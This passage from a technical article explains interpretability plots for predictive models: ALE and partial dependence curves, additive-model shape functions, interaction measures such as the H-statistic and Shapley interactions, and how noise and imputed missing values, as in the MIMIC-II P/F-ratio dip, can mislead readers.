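The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the inner sum runs over the cases in interval k.

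The bank's three customers can be placed in the age intervals 17.5 to 32.5, 32.5 to 47.5 and 47.5 to 62.5, one in each. The customer with 3 years in work gets a score of 23.125 at age 17.5 and 38.125 at age 32.5, a difference of 15. The other two customers' scores also differ by 15 across their intervals, so the ALE curve rises by one point per year of age. The calculation changes no customer's age by more than 7.5 years. With real data the intervals can be much narrower.

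A simpler method is to average the predictions for people who really are about 25, then for people who are about 26, and so on. This also avoids impossible people, but it combines the effect of age with the effects of features that change with age. If the score were age plus years in work, and each extra year of age came with an extra year in work, the curve for age would rise by two points per year instead of one. Taking differences for the same person removes the contribution of years in work, because that contribution is the same at both ends of the interval.

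ALE plots also need fewer runs of the model. They take two runs per case however many points the curve has, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points takes 50 runs per case.

Apley and Zhu compared the two plots on a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 17,393 hours of data. They plotted the predictions against the "feeling temperature", which takes humidity and wind into account. The partial dependence curve kept rising even above 40 °C. The ALE curve peaked at about 26 °C and then fell, which is much closer to how people behave. This doesn't prove that the ALE curve is correct, because nobody knows the true curve for this network. However, the features were highly correlated, and partial dependence failed under that condition in the experiments where the correct curves were known.

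ALE does not solve the averaging problem. In the drug example, raising the dose by one unit changes the prediction by +1 for carriers and −1 for everyone else. The average difference is 0 in every interval, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

If the two features in x₁ × x₂ are correlated, the ALE and partial dependence curves can have different shapes. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, Apley and Zhu's formula gives an ALE curve of 0.4 × (x₁² − 1), which is U-shaped, while the partial dependence curve is flat. Every case in this model has a straight ICE line with a slope of x₂, so neither curve has the shape of a typical case's line. Apley and Zhu say it is unclear whether either curve means much when the interaction is this strong.

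It is also easy to read too much into an ALE curve, even when there are no interactions. The curve for age adds up small changes in the model's output, each calculated from different people. It doesn't show what the model would output for a 25-year-old whose age rose to 60 while their years in work stayed at 3, because the model is unreliable for that combination too.

### Shape functions

A developer can avoid much of this by choosing a model that consists of curves to begin with. In an additive model, each feature has its own curve, called a shape function, and the prediction is the sum of their values. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death or fraud, the sum is normally the log odds, which the software then converts to a probability:

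log odds = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

β is a constant, and d is the number of features. Suppose β is −2, which corresponds to a risk of 12%. A patient's heart rate adds 0.8 and their age adds 0.5. The total is −0.7, a risk of 33%. Anyone with the plots can repeat this calculation by reading one value off each curve.

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, call the plots an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. They train a small neural network for each curve and shift every curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A positive value then means the feature raises the prediction compared with the baseline, and a negative value means it lowers it. The explainable boosting machine, another popular type of model, builds each curve from many small decision trees.

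This calculation does not work in general with partial dependence curves. In the drug example with an average dose of 2, the partial dependence is 0 for every dose and +2 for carrying the variant. For a carrier on a dose of 4, adding these values gives 2, but the model predicts 4.

Liu and colleagues prove that for an additive model, partial dependence and ALE both give the shape function, apart from a vertical shift, however strongly the features are correlated. For a yes-or-no outcome, the plots must show log odds instead of probabilities. Combinations of feature values that no real person could have don't distort the curve, because the other features add the same amount at every point.

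The vertical axis shows log odds, so the same increase changes a patient's risk by different amounts depending on where the risk starts. Adding 0.8 to the log odds raises a risk of 12% to 23%, but a risk of 88% only to 94%. An expert who reads 0.8 as a fixed number of percentage points will misjudge many patients.

An additive model can't represent an interaction unless the developer adds a term for it. Sometimes this doesn't reduce accuracy. On a dataset for detecting credit fraud, Agarwal and colleagues' model scored 0.980 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.978 for an unrestricted neural network and 0.981 for a large set of boosted trees. These differences are within the variation between test runs. But for predicting house prices, its typical error was about 14% larger than that of the unrestricted network. So a fraud analyst might lose no accuracy by using an additive model,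 but the developer has to check this on the data in question.

### Correlated features make shape functions ambiguous

An exact description of the model can still be misleading, because different sets of curves can give the same predictions. If every customer started work at 22, these three models give every customer the same score:

- score = 10 × age
- score = 5 × age + 5 × years in work + 110
- score = 15 × age − 5 × years in work − 110

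An expert would conclude from the first model that years in work don't matter, from the second that they raise the score, and from the third that they lower it. No one can tell from the data which is right. The same is true of curves of any shape, because the developer can subtract from the curve for years in work whatever they add to the curve for age.

Real features are rarely tied together this tightly, so some sets of curves usually fit the data better than others. But the difference in fit can be small, and then the curves depend largely on how the software fits the model. Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *FAST*, demonstrated this with house-price data. They lowered prices by $20,000 in all districts with a median income above $40,000, which created a sudden drop in the income curve. An explainable boosting machine and their own method, FAST, both showed the drop clearly.

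Then Liu and Mazumder added 10 artificial features correlated with income and retrained both models. The boosting machine updates its features in turn, so it spread the effect of income over income and the artificial features, and the drop became hard to detect. FAST updates the most useful feature first, so it kept most of the effect in the curve for income, where the drop was still easy to see.

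FAST gave the better picture here because Liu and Mazumder had put the drop in one feature and the other 10 were noisy imitations of it. If several correlated features each had a real effect, a method that tends to use one of them could attribute the others' effects to it. Liu and Mazumder also point out that someone could add correlated features on purpose to hide how a model treats a sensitive attribute. A reviewer should therefore look at correlated features together and check which other features the model uses before concluding from a flat curve that a feature is harmless.

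Partial dependence and ALE plots don't remove the ambiguity, since they describe whichever model the software has fitted. The bicycle model used both the actual temperature and the feeling temperature, which are highly correlated. The ALE curve for the feeling temperature shows only the part of temperature's effect that the network happened to assign to that feature. An analyst would have to change both temperatures to find out what the network predicts for a hot day.

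### Why a curve is not a causal effect

All four plots show how the model's prediction changes with its input. If an analyst types in a different age, the prediction changes exactly as that person's ICE line shows. This is useful to someone who wants to know how a different entry on the form would change a credit score. The plots do not show what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world.

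A model uses anything that helps it predict, whether or not it causes the outcome. A hospital's model might predict a higher risk of death for patients who have had many blood tests, because doctors order more tests for sicker patients. The curve would rise with the number of tests, but ordering fewer tests would save nobody. (Asthma seemed to protect patients in a well-known pneumonia model for a similar reason: how doctors treated them.)

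In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated data with five features, only two of which caused the outcome, and fitted a linear model. The model explained 94% of the variation in the outcome and gave all five features nearly equal weights, between 0.32 and 0.34 ignoring sign. Its plots would be five straight lines of almost equal steepness, and they would not show which three features had no causal effect.

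Changing one feature in the real world can also change others. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from exercise and body weight, and both actually affect blood pressure. The partial dependence curve for exercise holds each person's weight fixed. But a patient who starts to exercise may also lose weight, and the curve leaves out the effect of that weight loss on blood pressure.

A partial dependence curve can estimate an average causal effect, but Molnar and colleagues state that the model must perform well and the remaining features must be a valid adjustment set. Roughly, those features must account for everything that influences both the plotted feature and the outcome, and must exclude anything the plotted feature changes, such as weight in the exercise example. Judging whether they do requires knowing how the data came about, because the data alone can't show it.

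Data from a trial that assigns treatments at random come closest to justifying a causal reading of these plots, because nothing about the patients influences which treatment they get. If the other features describe the patients before treatment and the model is good, the partial dependence on treatment estimates the average effect of switching treatments. This isn't true of the other features in the same model. In the depression trial, the lines for married and unmarried patients sloped in different directions, but the trial didn't randomly assign marital status, so the plot can't show that marriage makes therapy work better.

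## Plots of feature interactions

In the drug example, the dose curve was flat because the drug's effect depended on a gene variant. A plot of both features together would show this. Several methods exist for drawing such a plot, and they can give different results for how strong an interaction is, or whether there is one at all.

### What counts as an interaction

An interaction is what remains of the joint effect of two features after subtracting their separate effects. If each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), four runs of the model are enough to calculate it:

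interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

Suppose a model's risk score is 10 for a patient with neither diabetes nor kidney disease, 14 with diabetes alone, 13 with kidney disease alone and 20 with both. The separate effects of 4 and 3 would bring the score to 17, so the interaction is the remaining 3 points.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use this four-point difference to detect interactions, but warn against reading its sign as the direction of the joint effect. In their example, a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, and the words "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction even though together they should count as negative. The same could happen with the two diseases. If the score with both were 15, the interaction would be −2, and a physician who saw a blue cell might think the combination protects patients. But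 these patients would have the highest score of all.

The answer also depends on the scale. The table shows two invented models, each measured in probability and in log odds.

| | Neither feature | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, probability | 5% | 27% | 27% | 73% | +24 points |
| Model A, log odds | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Model B, probability | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
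| Model B, log odds | −2.20 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.50 |

Model A has an interaction only on the probability scale, and model B only on the log-odds scale. Log odds are better for checking how an additive model reaches its prediction, because the model adds its terms on that scale, while probabilities are better for comparing how many more patients would fall ill. Readers can't tell what an interaction means if the plot doesn't name its scale.

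### The two-feature surface and the H-statistic

A two-feature partial dependence plot gives every case the same pair of values, v₁ and v₂, and averages the predictions:

PD₁₂(v₁, v₂) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v₁, v₂, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ stands for the other features of case i. The software repeats this calculation over a grid of values and draws the result as a heatmap or a curved surface. In the drug example, the prediction would rise with the dose for carriers and fall for non-carriers.

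A two-feature plot shows each feature's separate effect as well as their interaction, so a strong colour gradient doesn't mean that the features interact. With f = x₁ + x₂, one corner is the brightest and the opposite corner the darkest, although there is no interaction. To detect one, the reader has to check whether a step along one axis changes the prediction by the same amount at every value of the other feature, which is hard to judge from colours.

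Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, put a number on it. Their H-statistic compares the surface with the sum of the two one-feature curves, after shifting all three to average zero over the data:

H² = Σᵢ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σᵢ PD₁₂²

Each sum runs over the cases, using each case's own feature values, so H² is the share of the surface's variance that the separate curves can't reproduce.

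Suppose the model f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ has two independent features, each equally often +1 and −1. Averaging f over x₂ gives x₁ as the curve for the first feature, and averaging over x₁ gives x₂ for the second.

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Sum of the two curves | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |

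The squared remainders average 0.25 and the squared predictions average 2.25, so H² is 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. For f = x₁x₂, both curves are flat, so the remainder is the whole prediction and H² is 1. Some charts show H instead of H², so the 0.11 would appear as 0.33.

H² can be high even when the interaction has little effect on the predictions. In the model f = 10x₃ + 0.1x₁x₂, where x₃ is another feature of the same kind, H² for x₁ and x₂ is still 1, but their interaction accounts for only 0.01% of the variance in the predictions. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the model's predictions when the user cares only about influential interactions.

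### Pairwise terms in additive models

Developers can add terms for pairs of features to an additive model:

log odds = β + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A heatmap of fᵢⱼ shows an exact part of the model, with no averaging over artificial cases. Unfortunately, the same model can have several such heatmaps. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this for two yes-or-no features. Suppose a model adds 1 to the score when a patient has both of two conditions, and otherwise adds nothing. A developer could write it in either of these ways:

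| | Neither condition | One condition | Both conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1, separate terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 1, pairwise term | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Version 2, separate terms | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Version 2, pairwise term | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total in both versions | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Versions 1 and 2 of the model give every patient the same prediction, but their heatmaps differ. The heatmap for version 1 shows that having both conditions raises the score, while the heatmap for version 2 shows a lower score for anyone with at least one condition.

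Lengerich and colleagues remove the ambiguity by counting as interaction only the variance that the separate terms can't explain. Their software subtracts each row's average from the table of a pairwise term and adds that average to the curve for the feature that defines the rows. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column average is zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions. If all four combinations of conditions are equally common, both versions end up with the same pairwise term, which is +0.25 when the patient has both conditions or neither and −0.25 when the patient has only one.

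These averages depend on how common each combination is. In this model, if each condition independently affects half of the patients, the interaction accounts for 33% of the variance in the scores. If each affects 90% of patients, the share is 5%, and if each affects 10%, it is 82%. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore run the same software and correctly report very different interactions.

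When Lengerich and colleagues applied the procedure to additive models trained on several real datasets, the effects before and after differed widely and sometimes contradicted each other. Anyone who reads such a heatmap needs to know whether the software made this correction and which patients' data it used.

### Shapley interaction values

The H-statistic and pairwise terms describe the whole model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) splits the Shapley values for a single prediction into separate effects and interactions. Each case gets a table with one row and one column per feature. For each pair of features, the method averages the four-point difference over groups of the other features and gives half of the result to each feature in the pair. A feature's separate effect is its Shapley value minus its shares of the interactions.

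In the model f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, a patient with both features at +1 has a prediction of 2.5. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1.25, with 1 from its separate effect and 0.25 from its share of the interaction. If x₂ is −1 instead, the Shapley value of x₁ falls to 0.75, because its share of the interaction is now −0.25. An ordinary attribution chart would show 1.25 for one patient and 0.75 for the other without showing why the same value of x₁ contributed less.

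The equal split is a convention. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the calculation to larger groups of features in tree-based models and describes several competing indices that use different rules to divide a prediction among the groups. The tables also grow quickly as features are added. With 20 features, each case has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### VINE and FINCH

Looking through 190 heatmaps is tedious, so researchers have built tools that search for unusual interactions. VINE (Britton, 2019) looks for cases that respond alike by grouping the individual (ICE) lines for one feature that have similar slopes. For each group, it then finds the single cut-off on another feature that best separates the group from the other cases, such as "not a working day". The plot shows each group's average line over the partial dependence curve.

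The partial dependence curve for the bicycle rentals in Washington peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a group of cases with much weaker peaks and labelled it as weekends and holidays. An analyst would not have needed to suspect this difference beforehand.

Britton evaluated VINE with three computer tests on public data about diabetes patients, Boston housing and bicycle rentals, without any users:

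- The labels described VINE's groups far more accurately than labels fitted in the same way to random groups.
- The feature in a label was among the three strongest partners by the H-statistic 61% to 66% of the time. Chance would give 23% to 30%.
- Adding up values read from VINE's lines came closer to the model's predictions than doing so with partial dependence curves on all three datasets. It beat the individual lines on two of them.

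The agreement with the H-statistic is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods run the model on the same kind of artificial cases and can make the same mistakes. All three tests also examine the models themselves, and Britton trained each model on the entire dataset, so the tests can't show whether the interactions would hold for new cases.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) starts from a single case and adds features one at a time. For an hour on a winter weekend in the bicycle data, the tool draws the average prediction for each hour of the day, then redraws the curve using only weekend data, and again using only winter weekends. This can continue for any number of features, whereas a heatmap can show only two.

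FINCH uses only real cases. When there are too few exact matches, it takes the most similar 5% of the data, with a minimum of 50 cases. In a plot by hour of the day, 50 cases leave about two per hour, so the curve can be very noisy. FINCH shows how the subset is distributed and can add the real outcomes to the plot. For 30-year-old women on the Titanic, the real outcomes showed that the model had underestimated their chance of survival.

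Because FINCH uses real cases, its curve mixes the effects of features that occur together. Kleinau and colleagues point out that first-class passengers, for example, were probably privileged in other ways that helped them survive. For yes-or-no outcomes, FINCH works with probabilities, so a model with no interactions in log odds can still appear to have some.

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts, one of whom had helped define its requirements. After a tutorial on the bicycle data, the participants used the tool on their own to answer questions about diabetes risk. They gave it an average usability score of 82 out of 100, and all understood the idea of narrowing down the cases, though some needed help. But all five struggled with the view that separates a new feature's own effect from its interaction, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Physicians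 and fraud analysts would probably find this view difficult too, but neither study tested such readers.

### Corners with few or no cases

A two-feature surface has a colour in every cell, including cells with no data. Even if 1,000 patients were spread evenly over a 20-by-20 grid, each cell would have only 2.5 patients on average. If the features are correlated, most patients lie along a diagonal and two of the corners are empty.

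In parts of a plot with no data, the model's output can look like a striking interaction. For example, VINE showed unusually low predicted bicycle rentals in spring between July and December, a combination that doesn't exist. Britton considers this useful for debugging, since an analyst who noticed it could drop either the month or the season. If the features were two blood tests, an expert might not know that a combination of results is impossible.

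A corner of the surface with only a few cases is harder to judge. In Friedman and Popescu's model of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, predicted house values rose sharply where neighbourhoods were very close to employment centres and had very few residents of low economic status. One of the model's rules added about $10,000 to the predicted house value in neighbourhoods like these that also had many pupils per teacher. The rule applied to five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay or Beacon Hill. The surface may be accurate for these neighbourhoods, but it is weak evidence about others.

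An analyst can check for empty corners by drawing the real cases as dots on the surface and leaving cells with too few cases blank. A low correlation coefficient does not rule out empty corners, because two features can depend strongly on each other and still have a correlation near zero, as Molnar and colleagues show. For corners with a few cases, the analyst can retrain the model on several random samples of the data and see whether the colour stays the same. A two-feature accumulated local effects plot also reduces the problem of empty corners, because it changes each case's feature values only slightly.

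### Correlated features

Correlation between features can create a false interaction even when there are plenty of cases. Suppose risk depends only on the square of x₁, a patient's systolic blood pressure measured from the average, so that very low and very high values are both dangerous. Diastolic pressure, x₂, has no effect of its own but is closely correlated with x₁. The two are usually high or low together, so x₁x₂ is close to x₁². If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the product accounts for 95% of the variation in the square.

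A model that learned the product would predict well, but its surface would show danger only where both pressures were high or both were low. A physician would wrongly conclude that the combination matters. The H-statistic would reinforce this mistake, since H² would be 1 because both partial dependence curves of x₁x₂ are flat. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that aren't present in the real relationship. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) similarly warns that a rule containing several features may only reflect the separate effects of correlated features.

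The most direct check is to train a second model with flexible curves but no interactions, and compare the two models on new cases. In the blood pressure example, the second model would do at least as well, which would remove the reason to believe in the interaction. For the Boston houses, the error was 0.33 with interactions and 0.37 without, on a scale where always predicting the median gives 1. This is some evidence that there are interactions, but not evidence for any particular pair of features.

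Lengerich and colleagues' correction also helps if it uses the real joint distribution of the features. For the model x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.95 between the features, it moves almost all of the variance into the single-feature curves and leaves 0.3% as interaction.

Developers of tree-based models can reduce the problem during training. Friedman and Popescu adjust the training algorithm to favor splitting again on a feature already used in the same branch over switching to a correlated one. They recommend favoring reuse as strongly as possible without making predictions worse.

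### The most striking of many pairs

An analyst who looks at all 190 pairs of 20 features and shows an expert only the most striking plot will probably show something that looks convincing, whether or not any interaction is real. If each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be 9.5 false alarms on average. VINE and FINCH make this kind of search easier. FINCH ranks the features the user could add next by the strength of their interaction for the case in question.

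The H-statistic has no fixed threshold for a real interaction, because chance alone makes it larger than zero. Friedman and Popescu work out how large it gets by chance:

1. Train a model that has no interactions.
2. Shuffle its errors among the cases and add them to its predictions. This gives artificial outcomes that involve no interaction. (For yes-or-no outcomes, draw them at random from the predicted probabilities.)
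3. Train the full model on these artificial outcomes and calculate H.
4. Repeat this several times and compare the results with H from the real data.

The artificial datasets keep the real features and their correlations, so they also show how often correlation alone produces a high H. Friedman and Popescu tried the procedure on 5,000 generated cases with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. Using ten artificial datasets, they correctly found one interaction among three features and another between two, and no others among the ten features they examined. The test was fairly easy because the interactions were strong and the features were independent.

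Comparing each pair separately still does not account for the search across many pairs, which makes a false alarm more likely. The Bonferroni correction, which Molnar and colleagues describe for tests of many features, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 190 pairs, 5% becomes 0.026%, and testing at that level would take at least 3,800 artificial datasets. Comparing the largest H among all the real pairs with the largest H in each artificial dataset takes far fewer. Nineteen are enough to limit the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 20, as in Goldstein and colleagues' visual test.

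Bonferroni also misses many real interactions. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) offers a less strict method called Diamond, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the interactions it reports. Diamond adds dummy features that have the same correlations as the real ones but carry no extra information about the outcome. Interactions that involve a dummy are false by construction, so Diamond uses their number to estimate how many of the others are false. At a limit of 20%, an expert given ten interactions should expect up to about two to be false.

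## Noise and non-predictive features in the plots

Chance can produce a striking pattern even in a single plot, without any search through many pairs of features. Suppose every patient in an intensive care unit has the same 10% risk of death, and an analyst sorts 2,000 of them by a blood test into 50 groups of 40. The observed death rates will differ between groups, with a standard error of:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 40) = 0.047, or about 4.7 percentage points

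The usual 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either side of the true rate, or 0.7% to 19.3%. With 50 groups, two or three will fall outside it by chance. There is an 88% chance that at least one group has a death rate of 20% or more, twice the true rate. That would be a jump of 0.81 on the log-odds axis of a shape function. A physician could probably think of a medical reason for it.

Larger groups reduce the standard error, but slowly. Groups of 160 patients would halve it to 2.4 points, but would also blur any real effect confined to a narrow range of the blood test. In a group of three patients, the standard error is 17 points. The best check is a new set of patients, because a group that reached 20% by chance has only a 4% chance of doing so again.

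### Displays that reveal noise

The simplest display is a strip along the plot that shows where the data lie. Agarwal and colleagues, who introduced neural additive models, draw pink bars behind each shape function, darker where there are more cases. In their plots for intensive care patients, the white regions typically contain only a few cases, and the curves there vary much more between trained models. The shade shows only relative density, so the darkest bar could stand for 40 patients in one dataset and 40,000 in another. A count next to the strip makes it more useful.

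A second display shows how much the curve changes when the software retrains the model on a different sample of the data. One common way is to draw as many patients as the dataset contains, allowing duplicates, train a new model on them, and repeat this many times. The spread of the curves at each value of the feature forms a band. Agarwal and colleagues train each model on a different random split of the data and draw every curve as a thin, semi-transparent line, so the lines merge where the models give similar results and spread out where they don't.

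The researchers used both displays to judge an odd detail in a model of credit scores. Using more of one's credit limit generally lowers the score, but below about 10% of the limit, the curve rises slightly. The researchers trust this rise because most applicants are in that range and every model in the ensemble shows a similar curve.

A narrow band can still surround a wrong curve. Retraining shows how the curve depends on which cases were sampled, but an error that affects every sample will appear in every curve. Retraining with one algorithm can also understate how far the curves could differ. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, retrained models on many subsets of the data and found that the results could be too similar to represent the full range of models that fit about equally well. A 95% band also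 normally applies to one point at a time, so a reader who scans 50 points should expect the true curve to leave the band somewhere.

Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) plot each training case by confidence and variability. A neural network goes through its training data many times, and after each pass the software records the probability that the network gives to each case's assigned label. The average of these probabilities is the network's confidence in the case, and their standard deviation is the variability. Cases with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, cases with high variability are ambiguous, and cases with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn. Mislabelled cases are often in the hard-to-learn group, so a fraud analyst looking for mislabelled transactions could start there.

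Correctly labelled patients can also end up in the same corner. If a group of patients all have a 10% risk of dying, a good model will settle on 10% for each of them. For those who died, it then steadily gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, as it might for a patient whose record wrongly says that they died. The map can show that a recorded outcome is surprising, but someone has to check the record to find out whether it is wrong.

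Goldstein and colleagues' visual test, which hides the real plot among 19 decoys, is a line-up test. In the simplest version, the software makes the decoys by shuffling the outcomes among the patients, which breaks any link between outcomes and features. The viewer must not have seen the real plot beforehand. Adding viewers has limited benefit, because they all see the same decoys and tend to pick the same striking one.

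Shuffling the outcomes also gives a weak test of a curve's details. A curve that rises steeply with age will stand out from 19 roughly flat ones, even if the small bump at 90 that interests the physician is noise. A test of the bump needs decoys with the same overall rise. The analyst can make them by fitting a smooth curve without the bump and drawing artificial outcomes from its predicted probabilities.

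### The dip in the blood-oxygen curve

Some strange patterns have causes other than chance, and the displays used to show noise can make them look more trustworthy. A well-studied example involves the P/F ratio ("PFratio" in the data) in MIMIC-II, a public dataset of intensive care patients. The ratio measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. The risk of death is high at low ratios and low at ratios near 1,000, but additive models trained on these data show a sudden dip in risk at about 332, with higher risk on both sides.

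Agarwal and colleagues trace the dip to missing values. Most patients had no measured ratio, and the missing ratios had been replaced with 332, the mean of the measured ones. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) give the same explanation and value in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, explain why this produces a dip. A clinician can pinch a patient's fingertip and watch the colour return. If it returns quickly, the clinician assumes that the oxygen level is good and doesn't measure the ratio. In their data, the 60% of patients with no measured ratio were assigned the mean of the rest, 323.6. Since most of these unmeasured patients have healthy lungs, the model learns that the risk at this one value is about as low as it is above 1,000.

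The dip barely affects the model's accuracy, because its prediction is right for the 60% of patients whose ratio is missing. But it is dangerous for the few patients whose ratio really is about 323, because the model gives them a low risk when their risk is elevated. Redrawing the curve can't solve this, because no single height at that point is right for both groups. Chen and colleagues would give missing ratios their own code, such as −1.

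The density strip would help here by showing that most of the patients share a single value. A band from retraining would mislead, because every new sample would again contain thousands of patients at the mean, and the dip would appear in every curve with hardly any spread. Viewers would also easily pick the real plot out of a line-up.

Zhong and colleagues got a different result when they studied the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a certain type that fits the data almost as well as the best one. They approximated this set for additive models of the MIMIC-II data and drew 10,000 models from it. In 7,012 of them, the curve jumped down near a P/F ratio of 330, and in some of the others it jumped up. They suggested that the direction varied because the interval, or bin, at that point held only 0.012% of the data, which is about three of the 24,508 patients.

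Three patients are too few to constrain the shape of a curve. Log loss, a common measure of fit, penalizes a model by −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A model that gave three survivors a 99.9% risk of death would have a penalty of 6.9 for each, which adds only 0.0008 to the average over 24,508 patients. Always predicting the overall death rate of 12.25% gives an average loss of 0.37, so the best model's loss might be near 0.3. If the set allows losses up to 1% above the best, as in most of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the limit is about 0.003 above the best loss, and an increase of 0.0008 is well within it.

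The same calculation for the unmeasured patients gives a very different result. Suppose they make up 60% of the data and have a true risk of 8% (an invented figure). Doubling their predicted risk to 16% would raise the average loss by 0.017, more than five times the limit for staying in the set. A dip that contains 60% of the patients can't become a sizeable peak in an equally good model unless the model's other curves make up for the change.

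The two accounts probably don't describe the same thing. It is unclear whether the teams prepared their data the same way. Chang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both list 24,508 patients and 17 features, and Agarwal and colleagues also mention 17 features, so they may all have started from the same table. But Chen and colleagues report a mean of 323.6, while the other two papers report 332, so at least two versions of the data exist. The matching counts also don't show how each team filled in missing values.

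If Zhong and colleagues' data had the same filled-in values, the unmeasured patients can't have been in a bin with three people. That bin may have been a narrow one next to the mean, which could move up or down while the large group beside it could not. Or their data may have treated missing values differently. Their appendix doesn't resolve this, since it cites earlier work for the view that mean imputation (filling gaps with the mean) caused the jumps and that the jumps have no physical meaning.

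Missing values explain the dip that the other three teams saw much better than a lack of data does. They account for its position, its depth and the large number of patients, whereas a lack of data explains only why a curve might be unreliable. An analyst with the dataset could settle the question by counting the patients whose ratio exactly equals the mean, giving them a separate code and retraining the model.

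### Finding other filled-in values

Agarwal and colleagues give two signs of this problem. The jump occurs at the feature's mean, and it goes to the level of healthy patients. Filling in missing values with the mean doesn't change the mean, so an analyst can find the suspicious point without the original records.

Chen and colleagues automated the search with software that measures how sharply each curve bends at each bin, flags roughly the most extreme 5% of bins, and reports a feature if one of the flagged bins contains the feature's mean. In MIMIC-II, it reported 4 of the 13 continuous features, including heart rate, where the spike was too small for the researchers to have noticed it by eye. It reported none of the features with complete data, which is reassuring, but a flagged spike is only a reason to look at the data.

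More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can introduce worse errors. Chen and colleagues tried MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other features, and a method that averages the values of similar patients. Doctors had skipped the measurement for some patients because they assumed the ratio was normal, but both methods gave these patients ratios well below 1,000. This spread low-risk patients over ratios from 0 to 800 and lowered the predicted risk of patients in that range who were actually ill. The error affects more people than the dip does, and it is harder to see because it doesn't produce a single suspicious spike.

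A code for missing values can create a false pattern. In a dataset of pneumonia patients, 91% had no recorded heart rate, and the missing values were coded as 0. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, the range that includes healthy people. The model drew a flat line across this gap, from the dangerously low rates to the dangerously high ones, so it would add 0.22 to the risk score of anyone with a normal recorded rate. It subtracted 0.04 from the scores of the patients coded as 0, most of whom probably had normal heart rates. Chen and colleagues report that previous users of the data had not noticed the problem. A strip showing where the data lie would have been empty from 38 to 125.

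When missing values have their own code, that code's position on the curve can help show whether they are missing at random. If they were, the patients with a missing value would be an average group, and their score would be near zero. Chen and colleagues test this by dividing the score by its standard error. A test at the usual significance level should give a false positive about 5% of the time. On artificial data with randomly missing values, theirs did so in 8% of datasets when 10% of the values were missing, but in only 0.5% when 20% or 30% were missing. It was less sensitive than an older standard test, detecting non-random gaps in about 90% of datasets rather than all of them. However, an expert can see its result directly on the plot.

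### Equally good models with different curves

Even with clean data, the curve depends on the algorithm used to fit the model. Chang and colleagues compared several ways to train additive models, including splines, which produce smooth curves, and boosted trees, which produce steps. The four best methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866 over ten datasets, but their curves were often very different.

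One of the datasets describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and the models predict who will reoffend. A boosted-tree model that always updates the most useful feature first showed practically no effect of race, while a spline showed a strong one. Their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743, a difference far smaller than the variation between test runs. A third method suggested that the length of a defendant's jail stay had no effect on risk, whereas the spline showed risk rising strongly with it. Someone checking the model for racial bias could reach opposite conclusions depending on which software the developer used.

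Each method also misses or invents some details. In the MIMIC-II data, the spline couldn't bend sharply enough to follow the dip at 332, so it spread the dip over ratios from about 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. A physician looking at this smooth curve would have no reason to suspect the missing values.

Tree-based models have the opposite weakness. In the same data, their curves for systolic blood pressure drop near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that doctors start more aggressive treatment at these thresholds, which lowers the risk of patients just above them. This is plausible, but one of Chang and colleagues' own experiments weakens it. They kept the real patients' features but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve, so treatment thresholds could not have affected them. The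 tree-based models' curves still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. At least some of the apparent treatment effect may therefore come from the algorithm and the distribution of blood pressures.

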